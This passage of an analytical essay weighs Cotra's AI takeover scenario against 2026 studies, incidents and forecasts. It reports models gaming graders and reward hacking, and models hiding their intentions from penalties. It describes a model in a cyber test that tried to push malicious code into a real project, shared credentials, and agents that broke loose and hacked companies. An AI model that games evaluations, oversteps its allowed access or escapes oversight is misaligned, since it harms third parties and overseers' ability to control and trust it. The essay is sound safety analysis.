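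In one example, which the researchers picked for its clarity, a user asked for an odd number, but the model could see that the grader rewarded even ones. The model explicitly disregarded the user's request so that it could satisfy the grader.

Højmark and colleagues also compared gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published, with versions of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the versions trained to cheat.

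These results support Cotra's claim that training can select for the strategy of working out what earns reward, but they do not show that the models value reward for its own sake. As Højmark and colleagues note, a model might please the grader to protect some other goal, and their measurement cannot distinguish that motive from valuing reward itself. Turner's doubt about what models ultimately want is therefore unresolved. The effect also varied between tests, and some models recognized similar setups as tests and chose what they thought the researchers wanted to see.

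### Whether good character survives later training

Not Relevant hoped that early good motives would last. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran an experiment similar to the one Cotra had suggested with red and blue things. They taught gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, a set of rules that included being honest, avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. The rules also included a preference for certain cheeses, which made it easy to check that the training had worked. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking the rules.

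In one version, the researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. The model without character training went from giving harmful answers 8% of the time to 82% in 60 steps. The models with character training reached 60% in that time, but had nearly caught up after 120 steps. When the researchers also rewarded these models for following their rules on some of the other prompts, the rate rose more slowly, reaching 65% after 120 steps.

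The character-trained models were also more likely to reason that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon". They did this in 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the model without character training.

In the other version, Khursheed and colleagues trained the models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. On tasks that could be passed only by cheating, the ordinary model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to cheat too. Some of the character training lasted, since these models still cheated less than the ordinary model on written tasks unlike the ones in training. That partly supports Not Relevant, but the surviving motives did not prevent the rewarded behavior. A larger model with more thorough character training might cheat less.

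Learning to cheat can also lead to other kinds of misbehavior. Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that training on overt reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) increased misaligned behavior on prompts unlike those in training. This is evidence against the hope that faulty rewards would teach a model a few bad habits without changing the rest of its character. Training prompts that present the cheating as part of the task can reduce this effect but do not always prevent it. Other researchers have found that penalizing models for revealing bad intentions in their reasoning can teach them to hide those intentions.

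### The July 2026 hacking incident

Researchers got some evidence by accident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring hacking skills with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28, 2026. Its technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, records 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

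In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge by getting malicious code into a real open-source project. It created a GitHub account and tried to persuade the maintainer to accept the code. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model reasoned that GitHub was probably real but still treated the developers as part of the test. In another run, it published its own account credentials so other agents taking the test could use them, and later left instructions for working together.

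The model might have been confused about who was real. AISI was uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people, according to the report that Willison quotes. Confusion is easier to explain in four other incidents that Anthropic reviewed, where Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access but a misconfiguration had given it access.

If Mythos 5 recognized that its targets were real people, the incident fits Cotra's expectation that models will knowingly go against what people want to succeed at a task. But the model was trying to solve the challenge it had been given, and nothing in the incident shows that it wanted lasting control. The EA Forum commenter's picture of a model with strong habits and no long-term goals could explain the incident just as well.

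None of these experiments or incidents tested what a model would do if a takeover could succeed. The o3 snapshots had an opportunity to break a promise, and Mythos 5 was given a hacking challenge. Cotra argued that researchers could not safely run such a test, because human civilization would have to be actually vulnerable to the model. She compared researchers to aliens who learn that a human spaceship will land in ten years and experiment on mice to find out whether humans are dangerous. She thought researchers could learn more from small AI models than the aliens could from mice, partly because the models can talk.

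## How likely and how fast: Cotra's estimates and what has happened since

### The 2022 figures

In *Without specific countermeasures* and a comment beneath it, Cotra gave four estimates that readers can easily confuse.

| Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| More likely than not | An AI takeover, if all three of her assumptions hold |
| About 25% | Doom from AI, whatever companies and governments end up doing |
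| More than 5% | Transformative AI within ten years, so by 2032 |
| 2 to 5 years | The time from deploying millions of copies of Alex to having the technology for a galaxy-scale civilization, if nobody deliberately slows things down |

The top two estimates are compatible because the higher one applies only if all three assumptions hold, and Cotra adopted two of them only for the sake of argument. Suppose she thought there was a 40% chance that all three would hold, a 55% chance of doom if they did, and a 5% chance if they did not. These numbers are only an illustration, but they give her overall figure:

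0.40 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.25

Doom and takeover are not quite the same event, since people could survive a takeover. If they were the same, Cotra's two estimates would imply that she thought the three assumptions would probably not all hold.

None of the estimates gives a date for the takeover itself. The 2 to 5 years is an estimate of how fast technology would advance once the copies were at work. Cotra warned that by the time everyone agreed that models were willing and able to seize power, an attempt might be only months away or might already have happened.

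The EA Forum commenter who doubted that Alex would pursue a simple goal offered different odds for an AI trained this way:

- 30% that its behavior would be basically fine, or easy to manage
- 30% that it would be unstable, with serious but not catastrophic results
- 30% that it would be unstable and sometimes catastrophic
- 10% that it would converge on some kind of catastrophic behavior

The commenter had not thought about the numbers for long, and read Cotra as giving the last outcome a probability of more than 50%. The commenter and Cotra were closer on the overall danger. The commenter thought a catastrophe was highly likely in the last two cases, which add up to 40%, because developers would probably make several attempts and see a range of behaviors.

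### How Cotra's views have changed

In 2022, Cotra thought the world could plausibly develop transformative AI in the next 15 to 30 years. When Rob Wiblin interviewed her for the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025, she expected AI to beat the best human experts at any task they could do remotely on a computer, probably in the early 2030s. Within another year or two, such systems might control enough robots to run chip factories and gather raw materials, and so make more of themselves.

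She also thought that, by default, the move from automated AI research to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people, might take only about 12 months. She would rather society took 10 or 20 years.

In January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. They included four extreme milestones.

| Milestone by the end of 2026 | Chance |
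|---|---|
| The leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed | 10% |
| AI beats the world's leading expert in every field, at similar cost and speed | 5% |
| AI systems and their machines could survive and multiply if all humans died | 2.5% |
| AI systems escape all human control and could withstand even a highly coordinated effort by the US military to stop them | 0.5% |

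The last milestone is the closest to a takeover. Cotra's main scenario for it starts with the automation of AI research in the middle of the year. Dividing 0.5% by 10% suggests that she gave such automation roughly a 1 in 20 chance of leading to loss of control by the end of the year. Her estimate for later years could be much higher, since an AI system might need more than a few months to reach that point.

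Some of these forecasts soon looked too cautious. Cotra had guessed that by December the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By February the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, though with a very wide margin of error. In her March post, she raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours. She kept the chance of fully automated AI research in 2026 at 10% and thought it much more likely within three to five years. But she no longer saw any solid trend that ruled it out sooner.

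She also underestimated progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 169, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. Cotra is a good forecaster by the standards of the field, and came third out of more than 400 people in a survey of predictions for 2025, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*.

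Cotra has also become more hopeful about using AI systems to supervise one another, which she had doubted in 2022. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she was "fairly optimistic" about having early AI systems help control and align the next generation, which would then do the same for the one after. She expected that human checks would let people get useful work from systems they didn't fully trust, as long as those systems were not yet superintelligent.

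All these probabilities are personal judgments. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change the world slowly, have argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) strongly disagrees with them about the danger but has more sympathy for this argument than most people who share her worries. She values rules of evidence that people can accept whatever they believed beforehand, even though such rules make science slow to reach the truth.

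### How much faster AI research has become

Cotra's story depends on AI speeding up AI research. The METR investigation of Anthropic found that progress had roughly doubled in speed, which is the most direct evidence that this has begun. In a November 2026 post, Cotra called the investigation the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She worked out how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must have become to produce such a speedup.

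A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. Researchers improve only the methods, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the methods must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Suppose each used to contribute 0.5 units of growth, for a total of 1. To reach 2 while computing power still contributes 0.5, the methods must contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because of the uncertainty.

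Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labor and experiments matter equally, so the rate of progress grows only with the square root of labor. Improving the methods 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. Because researchers find the easy improvements first, labor must keep rising to sustain the new pace, so she estimates that they would need roughly 10 times as much. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about 12 times.

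Cotra compares the effect to a time warp in which a researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, not to giving each researcher nine assistants. If improvements continue to compound, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Assuming again that computing power and methods contributed equally to the earlier growth, the low end would require about 2.6 times as much labor and the high end 25 times, before allowing for discoveries getting harder. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but the public cannot check much of its reasoning because the published report leaves out most of the evidence its investigators found most informative.

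Automation of research at OpenAI is still uneven. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Because its agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, OpenAI still needs its human researchers, so Cotra's 10% milestone looks out of reach for the company as of October, despite the doubling since March.

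These results also bear on her assumption that HFDT scales far. A machine learning researcher commenting on the essay on the EA Forum gave the assumption a probability of approximately zero. The researcher thought that current methods could not teach a model to come up with hypotheses or judge experiments, because useful feedback on such work is rare and slow. Another commenter replied that people could have made a similar argument about language models five years earlier. Agents now do a substantial share of the research at a leading AI company, which makes a probability near zero very hard to defend.

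Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, though he did not expect it in 2026. He thought this was more likely with a model behind the frontier than with a leading one.

### The case for slow diffusion

Wiblin points out that informed people disagree about AI's effect on economic growth by a factor of a thousand or more. Some expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, while others expect growth to peak at 1,000% a year.

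Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate inventing new AI methods from developing useful products and from the changes that people and organizations must make to use them. Each step has its own delays. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous have good reasons to be even slower. A model's capabilities can therefore improve very quickly while its economic effects take decades to arrive.

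Economic history gives this view some support. As Cotra explains in the 80,000 Hours interview, its defenders point out that leading economies have grown by about 2% a year for more than a century. Electricity, television and computers did not visibly raise that rate, though some people expected each of them to cause a boom. People who expect fast growth look back to 3000 BC, when growth was perhaps 0.1% a year. They argue that it accelerated because more people had more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people. They think AI systems and robots that could build more of themselves would restart that loop.

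The American economy still looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, near the bottom of the range for the previous two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026). A quarter of businesses use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, no more than before.

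These figures count against an explosion across the whole economy so far, but they provide little evidence about the earlier stage of Cotra's story, in which Magma uses copies of Alex to improve the next version of Alex. Magma can do this without waiting for hospitals to change their procedures, because an AI company makes software and can adopt its own tools as soon as they work.

Slow diffusion would matter more later, when AI must change the physical world. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that most of the remaining disagreement is about this stage. Many people who are not very worried about AI have come to expect human-level systems soon, but think those systems will take a long time to transform anything outside a computer. To make the dispute concrete, she supposes that from 2028 AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in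 fields such as batteries and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. An answer close to one would leave people much more time to notice a problem and respond before AI systems could hold power on their own.

### Whether companies would deploy so freely

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would give a great deal of power to an unproven system. They expect it would first have to prove reliable where less was at stake. In Cotra's story, such trials do not prevent a takeover, because Alex passes them all.

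Companies already give AI agents work that nobody can check line by line. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes converting about 535,000 lines of code to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. That is nearly 50,000 lines a day, far more than one person could read closely. Supervisors in this position must judge the work largely by its results, as Magma does with Alex.

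Cotra would like AI companies to publish the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews. This figure would show how much authority the companies had handed to AI. It also matters for the pace of AI progress, because requiring people to approve each step limits how fast research can go.

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR investigated the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found it plausible that the companies' own agents could launch a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people knowing, and that they had a motive to do so. This is much less than Alex's power over a civilization, but it means that companies have put agents to work without being sure they can trust them.

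Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recount that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI did not disclose this until the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that the incidents had been much worse than the first announcements implied. Yudkowsky and Soares campaign against building superhuman AI, so they have a reason to stress such events. Even so, the roughly two-month delay between the first escapes and the disclosure makes it harder to trust that a company would promptly share a warning sign.

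### Racing and safety effort

In November 2026, Anthropic departed from Cotra's racing assumption. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

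Amodei, who opposes a general pause, also outlined a law that would apply to every leading developer. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises, and the government could block dangerous training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would interrupt the feedback loop that Cotra's story depends on.

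Anthropic's delay appears to have a tiny effect on its own. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and the delay does not bind anyone else.

A company that paused alone for a few months could lose its lead, because competitors are close behind. Anthropic released its record-setting Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and by November 17 Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best freely downloadable model, which comes from China, was about three months behind.

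The leaders of several rival companies had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. Unless governments or rival companies make such limits binding, the racing assumption remains a fair description of the industry.

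The assumption of a naive safety effort has held up less well. Real companies have let METR look for signs of rogue agents, and one has delayed a training run partly for alignment reasons. But companies that do more than Magma may still not do enough. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies all plan to use AI to make later AI safe, and that this plan is most likely to fail because they will use too little of their AI for safety. A company whose AI can do the work of 100,000 brilliant researchers might put only 100 researchers' worth into safety, because its competitors would be using theirs to get ahead.

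### Three years or fourteen

METR's findings led several forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner, though some had already been moving that way. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines automated coding as the point when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

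Paul Christiano, whom Cotra credits with influencing her views on alignment more than anyone else, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*, November 2026). His reason, which is close to Cotra's, is that models are learning to game the grading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, writes that Christiano thinks a takeover could come within 6 to 12 months and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better.

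The alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving is also more pessimistic than Cotra was in 2022. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, twice Cotra's figure for doom.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, took part in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

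Even Erdil's forecast allows for considerable danger. If such an explosion has a 20% chance of happening before 2029, and a takeover would follow in half of those cases, the risk from that route is 10%, though the takeover itself might come after 2029. The figure of one half comes from Cotra's claim that takeover is more likely than not, which applies only if her assumptions hold. Someone who accepts Erdil's timing but thinks companies will find effective safeguards would put the risk lower. Christiano's high risk within three years requires both a much higher chance that powerful AI arrives in that time and little confidence that anyone will be ready for it.
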